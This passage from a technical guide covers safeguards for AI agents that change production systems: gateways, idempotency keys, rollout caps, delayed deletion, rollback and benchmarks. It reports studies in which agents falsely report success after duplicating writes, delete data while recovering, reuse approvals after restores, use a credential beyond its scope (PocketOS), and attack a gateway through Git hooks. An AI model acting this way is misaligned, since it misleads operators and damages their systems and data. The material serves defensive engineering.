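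### Why two workers cannot claim one allowance

Suppose the gateway read the allowance in one step and wrote to it in another. Worker A reads "unclaimed", worker B reads "unclaimed", and both write "claimed" and carry on. KedgeFlow prevents this with an atomic rule:

If the allowance is unclaimed, mark it claimed and continue. Otherwise, refuse.

The database puts all transactions on an allowance in a single order. The first claim changes the allowance to "claimed", and no transaction changes it back. Every later claim fails because the allowance is already claimed, however many workers try.

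Replacing a grant also requires an unclaimed allowance, so the replacement fails if the allowance has already been claimed. If the replacement comes first, the old grant's claim fails because that grant is no longer current.

He and Yu derive a second property from this. Every request that leaves the gateway must have a matching grant, a successful claim and a later authorisation for the same attempt, even if an attacker controls the agent completely.

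Both properties hold only if the issuer and all gateways use the same storage, every route to the target requires a claim, and nobody returns the storage to an earlier state. If an operator restores last night's backup after a failure, allowances that workers used this morning become unclaimed again.

The issuer must also not create two allowances for the same change. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this can happen. A user confirms a transfer of $500, the issuer creates a single-use token, and the transfer succeeds, but the response never arrives. The agent asks again, and the issuer creates another single-use token for the same confirmation. The user pays $1,000, even though the agent used each token only once.

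Xu and colleagues propose keeping a lasting record for each combination of action and confirmation. A repeated request then returns the existing record, with whatever remains of its budget, instead of creating a new one. They found that a plain database record on a server gave the same protection as their signed token, so the protection comes from the lasting record. This method still fails if one decision produces two confirmations, for example because the approval page timed out and the reviewer clicked again on a fresh copy.

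### What the KedgeFlow tests cover

He and Yu tested the claim by having 32 or 128 workers compete for each of 1, 8 or 32 allowances:

- Attempts: (32 + 128) × (1 + 8 + 32) = 6,560
- Allowances: 2 × (1 + 8 + 32) = 82

In a test of the database alone, 82 attempts succeeded, one for each allowance, and the database refused the other 6,478. In another test, 32 calls reached the gateway at once with the same grant, and the target changed only once. Further tests altered the target or the parameters after approval, and the gateway refused each request before claiming anything.

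If the database works as intended, these results follow from the argument above, so the tests mainly check for mistakes in the program. He and Yu ran everything on one workstation, with three copies of etcd and a mock target, a small program that stands in for real infrastructure. They did not crash a machine or cut the network between the copies, although shared storage is most likely to go wrong under those conditions.

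The mock target was also unusual in that it checked the node's version and made the change in one atomic step. Some real operations let the gateway check only just before it sends the request, and others let it only inspect the effect afterwards. He and Yu require each operation to declare which of these three checks it supports. An operator would have to find this out for every operation an agent may use, because two operations from the same provider can differ.

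In one test, a deliberately permissive policy approved a harmful drain. The issuer signed the grant, the gateway claimed the allowance once, and the node drained exactly as approved. KedgeFlow ensures that the approved change is the one that runs, so it also runs harmful changes if they are approved.

### Following a lost response

In the shop, volume 7 holds 500 GB, and an engineer has approved adding 40 GB. The change could go wrong like this:

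1. The gateway claims the allowance and sends the request.
2. The control plane enlarges the volume to 540 GB.
3. The connection breaks before the response reaches the gateway.
4. After 30 seconds, the gateway stops waiting. It has the same information as it would if the request had never arrived.
5. The gateway records the outcome as unknown and leaves the allowance used.
6. The agent asks again, and the gateway refuses because the allowance is used.

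Without the refusal, a second request would enlarge the volume to 580 GB. But the gateway still has to find out what happened, because if the first request never arrived, the disk is still filling up. What it should do next depends on which outcome it can prove:

| Outcome | What proves it | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Not sent | The gateway's records show that it stopped before dispatch, and no worker can still continue | Ask for a new approval |
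| Sent, no effect | The target confirms that it refused or ended the request without changing anything | Look at the target again, then make a new proposal |
| Unknown | Nothing yet, as after a timeout or a crash | Ask the target about this attempt, or resend safely if the target allows it |

It is hard to prove that a request was not sent, because a record that says "claimed, not dispatched" may belong to a slow worker that is about to send it. A gateway crash makes this harder. By reading their code, He and Yu found five points between the claim and the final record where a crash would leave an allowance used and no result saved. They have not yet built a full recovery process.

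An error message does not prove that nothing happened. In one of He and Yu's tests, the mock target made the change and then returned status code 503, which normally means a service is unavailable.

The gateway also can't reliably tell from the volume's size whether the attempt succeeded. If the size is 540 GB, another agent may have enlarged the volume, and if it is still 500 GB, the first request may be in progress. KedgeFlow therefore changes "unknown" to "done" only if the target's report includes this attempt's identifier.

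### Checking before sending again

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how agents handle lost responses. Nine recent models worked with six simulated services, including one for deployments, and were instructed to perform every action exactly once. When a request had succeeded but its response was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of cases, because they checked before resending it. When the first request was still in progress, they checked, found nothing and sent another, and 56% of cases ended with a duplicate.

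Li also proves that checking alone cannot guarantee that a write happens exactly once if it does not support keys. If the first request never runs, the agent must eventually send it again to finish the task, say after ten minutes. But the first request might instead run after eleven minutes. Every check in the first ten minutes gives the same result in both cases, so the agent sends the second request in this case too, and the change happens twice.

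Waiting before checking helps if the operator knows the longest possible delay. When requests took 90 seconds to complete, waiting 120 seconds gave the right result in 99% of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of cases, and the average task took 50 minutes.

A check that can miss a recent change may be worse than no check. The strongest models duplicated 28% to 31% of non-idempotent writes they could look up afterwards, compared with 13% of those they could not. When they had no way to check, they usually asked a person, who could see what had happened.

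Agents also gave no warning about duplicates. In 90% of the cases with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. Operators therefore have to check the target's own records to find duplicates.

### What an idempotency key fixes

An idempotency key identifies one intended change. The gateway includes it in the request, and the target stores it with the result. If the same key arrives again, the target returns the earlier result without repeating the change. For volume 7, the gateway could resend the request with the original key, and the volume would end up at 540 GB.

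Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, compare the gateway's options in the three situations that can follow a timeout. The table gives the number of times the change happens:

| Choice after the timeout | First request never ran | First request still running | First request done, but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resend with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
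| Do not resend | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The gateway cannot tell which column it is in, and only the first row gives the right result in all of them.

In Li's experiment, letting every write accept a key reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first request or changed it for the second, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end.

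Models can also choose the wrong key because of how a prompt describes it. Liu and colleagues showed three models a valid key and an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". The other two models always chose the valid key. A gateway avoids this problem by creating the key itself and storing it with the approved change.

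A key works only if the target accepts it. In Li's simulation of typical services, only 2 of the 11 kinds of write that needed a key accepted one. Some AWS operations accept keys, and the earlier broker by He and Yu derives a key from each approval and passes it to them. Targets also discard keys after a time, which Liu and colleagues assume is 24 hours. A retry after that could repeat the change even with the right key.

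If the target accepts no keys, an operator can sometimes rewrite the change so that repeating it is harmless. "Set volume 7 to 540 GB" has the same result however often it runs, unlike "add 40 GB". This is still not as good as a key, because a late repeat would conflict with the change if an engineer had since enlarged the volume to 600 GB. The request should therefore also include the volume's expected version.

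### One permission and one effect

A single-use permission limits how often the gateway may start a change. It does not control what the network and the target do with the request afterwards:

| Method | Number of effects |
|---|---|
| Use the permission once and never resend | 0 or 1, or more if the network delivers the request twice |
| Resend until a response arrives, without a key | 1 or more |
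| Resend until a response arrives, with the same key | 1, as long as the target remembers the key |

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives the usual names for the last two rows, *at-least-once* and *exactly-once* execution. Every row except the first depends on the target eventually becoming reachable.

Double delivery is a problem for the first row. When the network in Li's simulation delivered a successful request twice, the strongest models ended up with duplicates in 74% of cases. They received no error that would have prompted a check. Only a key in the original request could have kept the second delivery from taking effect.

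KedgeFlow never resends a request automatically. This is safer for a target that accepts no keys, but if a request is lost, the shop's disk keeps filling up until somebody investigates. Xu and colleagues let the gateway resend requests. Their record moves from "issued" to "prepared" before the gateway contacts the target, and to "committed" when the target confirms the change. If the gateway crashes between those two steps, it restarts, finds the prepared record and resends the request with the same key. This seems better for targets that honour keys, because it completes the change at no extra risk.

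Operators also need to check for retries below the gateway. Many client libraries automatically resend requests that time out, without reporting the retry to the calling program. In Li's tests, such a library cut the share of tasks with exactly the right effects from 72% to 50%. A gateway that claims an allowance once and then sends the request through such a library can still make the change several times.

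### The costs of a gateway

The checks themselves add little delay. Hempel and colleagues measured about 2 milliseconds for each file operation and 1 millisecond for each network request in Kairos. InfoQ recommends that a policy decision take less than 100 milliseconds and that a worker start within 5 seconds in a staging environment. It warns that teams will bypass a slow gateway. Waiting for approvals takes much longer. If every failure uses up the approval, the wait grows, because a brief network fault can send a harmless change back to the reviewer. An operator could shorten the wait by letting a fixed rule reapprove low-risk changes.

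The gateway is also a new single point of failure. If KedgeFlow's storage or its credential broker is down, no agent can change anything. He and Yu ran three copies of their earlier broker, but all three depend on the service that provides the revocation counter and start rejecting all requests within about five seconds of losing contact with it.

The worst case is a gateway that depends on the system the agent is supposed to repair. If the shop's gateway keeps its queue on volume 7, the gateway will stop working when that volume fills, and the agent will no longer be able to enlarge it. The gateway should therefore run on separate infrastructure.

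Finally, the gateway concentrates powerful credentials in one place, just as a credential broker does. If the issuer's signing key is kept elsewhere, an intruder in the gateway can't forge new grants, but with the right credentials the intruder can make changes without a grant. GitHub reduces the potential damage by giving each write job only the permissions for its own kind of operation, so a job that opens issues cannot change code.

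An agent can also attack the gateway through files it controls. GitHub's write tools sometimes have to find a code repository in a folder the agent can edit, while holding a token that can write to GitHub. A repository can contain scripts that Git runs automatically, so an ordinary Git command in that folder might run the agent's code where the token is accessible. The specification therefore forbids any command that could start such a script while the gateway is looking for the repository. It also forbids treating a repository as an approved target if the repository's listed address is on a different host.

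## Containing and reversing a wrong change

Some wrong changes will pass every check and run exactly as approved. The damage then depends on how far the change spreads before somebody notices and how much of it the operator can reverse. DAPLab points out that the benefits of automation build up gradually, while the harm comes suddenly and currently has no real upper limit.

### Changing a few servers first

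A fleet is a group of servers that do the same job. In a *staged rollout*, an operator changes a small share of the fleet, watches the result, and then continues with the rest. If the online shop has 100 web servers, a new logging configuration might go to 1 server, then to 5, then to 25, and finally to all of them. If the new configuration stops servers from taking orders, the shop loses about 1% of its capacity in the first stage. In Google's outage of June 2025, by contrast, the faulty policy reached every region within seconds.

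Each rollout stage has to last long enough for a fault to appear. Suppose a fault affects one request in 10,000 and the first server handles 500 requests a minute. A five-minute stage covers 2,500 requests and has a 78% chance of passing without an error. A one-hour stage covers 30,000 requests, which lowers the chance to 5%. Some faults, such as a disk that takes a month to fill, take longer to appear than any practical stage lasts.

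The gateway, rather than the agent's instructions, should enforce the stages of a rollout. A staged rollout also needs many similar targets. The shop has only one orders database, so a change to it reaches everyone at once, and the operator has to rely on delays and backups instead.

### Capping the number of removals

A cap limits the damage even when nobody is watching. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that the shop's servers are idle and starts deleting them. At one deletion a second, all 100 would be gone in under two minutes. Now suppose the gateway allows 5 removals per ten-minute interval, and the agent uses its whole allowance at the start of each one. After *t* minutes, the number of servers gone is:

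5 × (*t*/10 rounded down + 1)

If an alarm stops the agent 25 minutes after the first removal, the shop has lost three batches, or 15 servers.

But the alarm may not start counting at the first removal. If the shop needs 80 servers to handle its traffic, customers notice nothing until the fifth batch. An alarm that watches for failed requests, and also takes 25 minutes, would then stop the agent much later:

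| Minutes since the first removal | Servers removed | Servers left | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95 | Nothing that customers notice |
| 25 | 15 | 85 | An alarm triggered by removals stops the agent |
| 40 | 25 | 75 | Requests begin to fail |
| 65 | 35 | 65 | An alarm triggered by failed requests stops the agent |

A cap on the total number of servers missing at once covers this case. If the cap is 20, the gateway refuses the fifth batch and the shop keeps the 80 servers it needs, even if an alarm fails. Planned maintenance can continue as long as replacement servers come back healthy, but at 5 servers every ten minutes, replacing the whole fleet takes more than three hours. An operator therefore needs a way to raise the cap for an urgent security fix.

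It is safer for the gateway to count all servers removed in the past ten minutes than to reset the count at fixed intervals. If the limit is 5 and the count resets at 10:10, an agent can remove 5 servers at 10:09 and 5 more a minute later. A request that deletes a group of 40 servers should count as 40 removals, and all agents need to share one count.

### Stopping the agent but not the repair

A stop condition is a measurement result, chosen before the change begins, that automatically ends the rollout. For the shop, a program outside the agent might stop the rollout if more than 1% of requests fail for two minutes or if fewer than 85 servers are healthy. The program should also stop the rollout if it no longer receives measurements, since the change may have broken the monitoring.

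Killing the agent's process doesn't stop requests it has already sent, and it can leave changes half-finished. Shutting down the gateway can be worse, because repairs may have to pass through it too. A better way to stop the agent is to revoke its permission to start changes while keeping a separate recovery credential working. People, or a simple recovery program, can then add servers back and undo recorded changes. The removal cap should not slow this recovery.

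Letting an agent clean up its own mistake is risky, even though it knows what it was doing. Abdelwahab warns that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse while trying to fix it. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) measures how often this happens, using recordings of agents that write code to operate simulated apps, mostly a shopping app. In some recordings, a block of code failed after some of its writes had taken effect, and the agent carried on from there.

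In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent did further harm. The estimated rate across all the recordings is 24.6%. In two thirds of the 30 cases, the agent repeated an earlier effect. In the others, it deleted existing data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. All 30 runs ended with the harm still in place. The rate was 29.5% for models from before 2025 and 14.6% for later ones, but most of the later cases came from a single small model, so they are weak evidence about today's leading models.

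A monitor that looked for repeated calls caught 75% of duplicates but only 41% of all harm, because it could not detect a first-time deletion by looking for repetition. Trofimov and Novikov therefore recommend limiting what an agent may write during recovery. The agent can use the record of a failed step as evidence of what it did, but not as permission to delete whatever the step touched.

### Delaying deletions on every route

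With delayed deletion, a delete request disables the resource immediately but erases its data only after a set period. Until then, someone can cancel the request.

After the PocketOS deletion in 2026, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* that deletions through the API would have the same 48-hour delay as those through the dashboard. Until then, the delay had applied only to the dashboard, which people normally use, and the agent had used the API, which is meant for programs. According to Abdelwahab, Railway now also delays the deletion of a volume's backups.

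An operator should check every other route to a deletion in the same way, including the command line, deleting a whole project, Terraform and automatic clean-up jobs. A delay on deleting volumes does not stop an agent from immediately dropping a table stored on a volume.

The agent must not be able to skip or shorten the delay between a deletion request and the erasure of the data, so the permission to erase data immediately should belong to a separate role. The delay must also be longer than the time people need to notice the loss. If an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen. If the volume holds month-end reports, people might not notice the loss for weeks. Notifying the volume's owner at the time of the request helps in both cases.

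When deletion is delayed, the shop keeps paying for a deleted volume until the delay ends, and an agent that deletes data to clear a full disk frees no space while the data stays on that disk.

### Backups under separate authority

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot destroy it. The backup should be in a different account, and the agent should have no access to any credential that permits deleting it, overwriting it or shortening its retention period. If the backup system logs in to production with read access and collects the data, production needs no credential for the backup account. Railway's off-site disaster backups come close to this arrangement from a customer's point of view.

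Replicas are live copies that receive every change within moments. They protect against a broken machine, but they also copy a wrong deletion, so they can't replace backups.

The operator also has to keep backups longer than mistakes stay hidden. If the shop backs up every night and keeps each backup for seven days, an error discovered on the tenth day is in all of them.

### Snapshots, inverse actions and compensation

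Suppose an agent tries to clear a stuck job in the shop's database at 14:00 and wrongly marks 300 paid orders as cancelled. The shop notices at 15:00. It has three ways to respond, and they repair different things:

| Method | In the shop | What remains wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a snapshot | Return the whole database to its state at 02:00 | Every order since 02:00 is missing |
| Applying an inverse action | Set the 300 orders back to "paid" | Corrections that staff made to those orders since 14:00 may disappear |
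| Compensation | Apologise to customers who received a cancellation email and ship their orders | The customers still received the email, and some have bought elsewhere |

An inverse action needs the earlier values, so the gateway should save them before it makes the change. In practice, one method of reversal is not enough. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as both returning to a checkpoint and compensating for effects that have already taken place.

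*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes attaching an identifier to each task and passing it to every system the task touches. A coordinating program could then find all of a task's writes and revert them, by restoring snapshots in systems that keep versions and by running compensating operations elsewhere. Undoing one agent's work must not undo another's, which rules out restoring a snapshot of a whole database that several agents share. The proposal leaves open how much to undo at once and when to let an agent repair a partial change instead.

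### Sagas

A *saga* is a sequence of steps in which each step takes effect on its own and has a compensation prepared in advance. If a step fails, a program runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order. The shop could move its orders to a larger volume like this:

| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| 1. Create volume 20 | Delete volume 20 |
| 2. Pause new orders and copy the existing ones to volume 20 | Resume orders on volume 12 |
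| 3. Switch the shop to volume 20 and resume orders | Copy new orders back and switch to volume 12 |
| 4. Tell suppliers the new address for order data | Send a correction |
| 5. Delete volume 12 | Cancel the deletion within 48 hours |

If step 3 fails before it takes effect, the program resumes orders on volume 12 and then deletes volume 20.

A transaction in a single database can hide unfinished work from everyone else until it is complete. No transaction covers a cloud provider, a database and an email service together, so other systems can see each step of a saga as soon as it happens. After step 1, another agent may find volume 20 unattached and delete it as unused. If the accountants' daily report runs during step 3, it may read volume 12 and miss the newest orders. The compensations can restore the volumes, but they do not correct a report that someone has already used. Labelling volume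 20 with the task that owns it reduces the risk of deletion, if the other agents' gateway checks the label.

Irreversible steps should come as late as possible. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of a travel booking with a refundable flight hold, a hotel reservation with a cancellation fee, and a confirmation email. Compensation after a failure cannot unsend the email, so Atomix delays such effects until it is safe to release them. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) likewise treats compensation as weaker than prevention for payments, messages and disclosures.

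Compensations can fail too, so the program must store its progress and be able to repeat them safely. It must also know whether the original step happened. If a request to add three servers timed out without taking effect, "remove three servers" would take away three that the shop was using.

### STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built STRATUS, a system that repairs cloud faults without human help and undoes its failed attempts. Separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it and try to repair it, but only the repair agent and an undo agent can make changes. STRATUS puts each change on a stack, together with the earlier state of the affected resource. To undo an attempt, the undo agent takes the changes off the stack from newest to oldest and restores each resource, without making any judgements of its own.

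STRATUS either refuses an action that cannot be undone or replaces it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. This approach suits Kubernetes, where engineers declare the state they want and the software works towards it, so restoring an earlier declaration often reverses a change.

To decide whether an attempt has failed, STRATUS calculates the severity of the system's problems:

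μ = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*

*A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service targets and *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights are positive. STRATUS keeps an attempt's changes if the severity afterwards is no higher than before, and otherwise undoes them. Chen and colleagues call this *transactional no-regression*, meaning that between attempts the severity never exceeds its level when STRATUS detected the fault. This holds because reads don't change the system, a kept attempt has not raised the severity, and undoing an attempt restores the system to its state before that attempt.

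The property assumes that only one agent writes at a time, that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that each attempt has a limited length, which STRATUS sets at 20 commands. Exact undo is the hardest to guarantee. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it remains difficult when applications keep their own state or interact with outside systems. The proof also does not cover changes that the agents did not make, such as the original fault getting worse.

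Even if the assumptions hold, the system can get worse during a repair attempt. In one of the paper's examples, a repair with a bad software image raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo returns it to 15. The paper calls these states hidden because other agents do not see them, but customers would. The severity formula also has no term for lost data. If an agent corrupted old records that no request needed at the time, the severity could stay the same, and STRATUS would then keep the change.

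With OpenAI's GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud faults, while the next best agent solved 6. On the 18 problems in ITBench, another such benchmark, it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. In eight of the ITBench problems, however, it relied on restarting the failing services, which made the artificial faults disappear. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not work on real faults that persist, such as a wrong configuration.

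They also tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab without some of its parts:

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Without undo, each new attempt started from the state the last one left, and retrying solved only one more problem. The comparison used 13 problems and one old model, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. It also counted completed repairs, so it does not show how much damage undo prevented.

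Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, reviewed 1,794 studies of reliability and scalability in cloud, edge and AI systems, and listed dependable operation by agents among the main gaps. Of the 1,003 studies whose setting was clear, 66.2% used prototypes or testbeds and 15.8% used production data or a production deployment. *AgentRewind* (2026) develops the idea of undoing and retrying by restoring the agent's context and environment together. It also keeps information from earlier attempts, so the agent remembers what failed when it retries.

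### Restoring the agent does not restore the world

Many agent frameworks save checkpoints so that a long task can continue after a crash. A checkpoint may contain the conversation, the agent's files or a whole virtual machine, but not the state of the cloud provider's systems.

Suppose the shop's agent requests a new server, the control plane creates it, and the agent crashes before its next checkpoint. The framework restores the agent to a point before the request, so the agent sends it again. The control plane might recognise the repeat if the two requests were identical, as they would be from a script. But a model generates the request afresh and may choose a different name or reference number, so the shop can end up with two servers.

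*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026, cited in the survey *Always-On Agents* by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this fault. An agent made a transfer through a simulated bank that used reference numbers to recognise duplicates. When the experimenters restored the agent to a checkpoint before the transfer, it generated a new reference number and paid again in all 10 trials, compared with none of the 10 trials without a restore. This is another reason for the gateway, not the agent, to create and store the idempotency key.

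A restore can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. In another test, an agent received a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After a restore, the agent could reuse the approval to delete another customer's data if the service checked only the signature, but not if the service kept its own list of used approvals. Zheng and colleagues propose a program that logs every irreversible effect and, after a restore, uses a model to compare new requests with the log. They have not built it, and the model could misjudge a request.

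Recovery from a failure can go wrong whether an agent saves its checkpoint before or after acting. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 96 tasks with lasting outside effects, such as payments and new resources, and caused a failure between the action and the checkpoint. When the agent acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 tasks, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it saved first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the checkpoint recorded an action that had never happened. Every test had a failure at the worst moment, so these figures do not indicate how often agents fail this way.

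A larger checkpoint can restore more state, but only the state it includes. In 1,735 test runs across five frameworks, Wu and colleagues found that restoring a whole virtual machine kept the agent's files and memory consistent, while other frameworks could restore old files alongside newer conclusions about them. In one of those frameworks, an agent removed malicious code and passed a security scan. A restore then brought back the malicious files but kept the scan result, and the agent released the malicious version. No checkpoint covered outside services. In another case, an agent resumed work on a test mailbox after the mail service had switched to a real one, and set up forwarding on the real mailbox. An agent that switches between a staging and a production database could make the same mistake.

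Before a restored agent writes anything, the harness should therefore give it the gateway's record of every change since the checkpoint, reread the current state of each target, and discard old check results. Few systems seem to go this far. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues reviewed, only 27 offer any form of rollback, and none reports how often recovery succeeds or how much overhead it adds. The 27 include systems that only correct the agent's own memory, so even fewer can reverse an effect on the outside world. The survey is not exhaustive, but Ding and colleagues deliberately searched for work on rollback.

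### What nobody can take back

If an agent prints a password in a public log, the operator has to replace the password and assume that somebody copied it, even after deleting the log line. Restoring a checkpoint can make credentials harder to revoke. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent creates a cloud credential and crashes before recording it. After the restore, the agent creates another and manages only that one, so the first stays active and nobody knows to revoke it.

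The sender of a message can't take it back but can send a correction. A payment may be refundable, but only if the recipient cooperates or the bank intervenes. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds physical harm, which an agent could cause if it controls machinery.

Restoring a snapshot also removes any writes the system accepted after it was taken, and this loss is easier to overlook. If the shop takes 40 orders an hour and restores its 02:00 snapshot at 15:00, it loses 13 × 40 = 520 orders. Many databases also keep a log of every write, which the shop could use to rebuild the database as it was just before 14:00 and lose only about 40 orders. It could also restore the old copy next to the live database and copy back only the 300 damaged rows. That keeps all the new orders, but somebody has to check each of those rows that staff have changed since the snapshot.

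### Rehearsing a recovery

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with agents that modify themselves, treats rollback as a procedure to test in advance. It recommends storing everything the procedure needs, including the earlier configuration, the versions of tools and APIs, and any migration steps. It also recommends identifying irreversible effects before enabling a change. The same preparation suits infrastructure, and the shop could rehearse a recovery like this:

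1. Switch off the agent's write access and confirm that the recovery credential still works.
2. Restore the newest backup into an isolated account that cannot send email or charge cards.
3. Compare the number of orders and the time of the latest one with the live database.
4. In a test environment, interrupt a saga after each step and run the compensations.
5. Restore the test agent from an old checkpoint and look for repeated changes in the target's own records.
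6. Write down how long the recovery took and how much data was missing.

The people who would be on call should do this without the agent or any system the incident could have disabled. At PocketOS, the third step would probably have shown that the newest backup the company could reach was three months old. The timing also matters because copying a 500 GB volume at 50 MB a second takes almost three hours, and the shop needs to know in advance whether it can stay closed that long.

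## Testing the safeguards and extending the agent's authority

A recovery rehearsal tests one safeguard. Before letting an agent change production, an operator needs to determine separately how often the agent makes good decisions and whether the safeguards work when it makes a bad one.

The damage depends on both. If an agent makes *w* writes a day, a share *b* of them are bad, and the safeguards let through a share *s* of the bad ones, the number of harmful writes a day is:

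*w* × *b* × *s*

In an invented example, two shops have agents that each make 200 writes a day. The first shop's agent is wrong once in 100 writes, but a faulty gateway lets everything through, so there are 200 × 0.01 × 1 = 2 harmful writes a day. The second shop's agent is wrong once in 10 writes, but its gateway stops 99% of the bad ones, which leaves 200 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.2 a day. A high benchmark score is evidence of a low *b* but is no evidence about *s*. With a good agent, a broken gateway can even go unnoticed for months, because the agent rarely sends anything the gateway should refuse.

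### What SREGym measures

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 90 problems in site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services running. In each problem, an application runs on a live Kubernetes cluster with simulated user traffic, and a program then introduces a fault. Many faults are wrong settings, such as a wrong network port, but others are code bugs, operating-system errors or failing disks. Some problems combine several faults. In one, a service gives up on requests after 50 milliseconds and retries them up to 30 times, so a brief shortage of processing power sets off a flood of retries that continues after the shortage ends. The benchmark can also add noise, meaning short disturbances unrelated to the fault.

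The agent can read metrics, logs and traces, and can run any command of kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line tool. It first submits a written diagnosis, which a model grades against nine questions. (On 100 sample diagnoses, the grading model agreed with a human expert on 95.) The agent then attempts a repair, and a program checks whether the fault has gone and the system is healthy again. Each agent had three runs at every problem. The table gives success rates without noise, then with it:

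| Agent and model | Diagnosis | Repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Changing only the model halved STRATUS's combined score. Newer models have come out since these tests and would probably do better.

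The kind of problem mattered as much as the model. On 34 problems that Clark and colleagues took from the older benchmarks AIOpsLab and ITBench, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the fault in 60.8% of runs without noise. On 13 problems with faults or combinations new to SREGym, it did so in 28.2%. Success rates for the other two agents with strong models fell even further. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were so few new problems, and Claude Code unexpectedly did better on them with noise (48.7%). But when a disk returned read errors, no agent identified the disk as the cause. They blamed the application, and none of the runs that Clark and colleagues examined for this suggested checking the disk.

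Agents also repaired faults they had misdiagnosed, succeeding in 22% to 62% of such runs, depending on the agent and the noise. Some kept testing new ideas until one worked, which is reasonable. Others matched a familiar symptom to a familiar fix, and an operator who looks only at outcomes would wrongly conclude that they understood the fault.

SREGym's repair check looks at the final state, so it does not count damage done on the way to a fix. An agent that restarts three healthy services before it finds the fault gets the same credit as one that makes a single correct change. An agent could also delete old records without losing credit, as long as the checks did not depend on them. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compared a dozen benchmarks and likewise found no stated check in SREGym for collateral damage, lost data or repairs that go too far.

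In Fu and colleagues' own benchmark, a repair passes only if the service recovers under continuing traffic and the repair is safe, meaning it survives a restart or a repeat of the trigger, leaves protected data intact and stays within the permitted scope. Emptying a queue to clear a backlog would fail. The best set-up passed in 64.3% of trials. Fu and colleagues also cite DBA-Bench, a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired the database in 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

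Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, count bad actions directly. Their agents face about 60 overlapping faults in an hour, and the risk score is:

Risk = (actions outside the incident's scope + forbidden attempts) / (executed actions + forbidden attempts)

If an agent executes 40 actions, 3 of them out of scope, and attempts 1 forbidden action, its risk is 4/41, or about 10%. A single forbidden attempt also halves the main score for the whole run. The best of ten methods scored only 41.3 out of 100, mostly because agents rarely finished a repair before the benchmark removed the fault. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's schedule is harsher than a normal hour in production.

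These newer scores are better evidence about the agent, but no public benchmark includes the operator's own gateway, policies and credentials. According to Clark and colleagues, an agent should do well on SREGym before anyone gives it access to production, but doing well does not prove that it is safe. They are clearly right that a good score isn't enough, but requiring one seems too strict for very narrow access, since an agent that may only restart one service doesn't need to understand failing disks.

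### Testing the safeguards directly

Tests of the safeguards do not need the agent at all. A tester can use the agent's credentials to send the requests that a badly mistaken agent would send. The place to do this is a copy of production with the same gateway and policies but separate credentials, because a failed test in production would be an incident. The main tests are:

| Test | What the tester does | Pass condition |
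|---|---|---|
| Known-bad changes | Submits changes that must never run, by every known route | The target's own records show no change, and a harmless change still goes through the gateway |
| Missing services | Switches off the policy service and each source of evidence, one at a time | The gateway refuses every change that needs the missing answer, except those on the emergency list, and people's emergency access still works |
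| Old approvals | Presents used, expired and altered approvals, then two copies of a valid one at once | The gateway refuses all the old ones and one of the two copies, and the target changes once |
| Lost data | Deletes a test data store of realistic size | Staff restore it within the agreed time, with no more than the agreed loss, and without the agent |

The first test includes a harmless change because a gateway that refuses everything would otherwise pass. For a similar reason, Fu and colleagues check that a correct repair passes their benchmark tasks and that doing nothing fails them. Past incidents are a good source of known-bad changes. An operator could request a volume deletion with a token meant for domains, as happened at PocketOS, or swap the state file before a Terraform destroy, as happened at DataTalks.Club.

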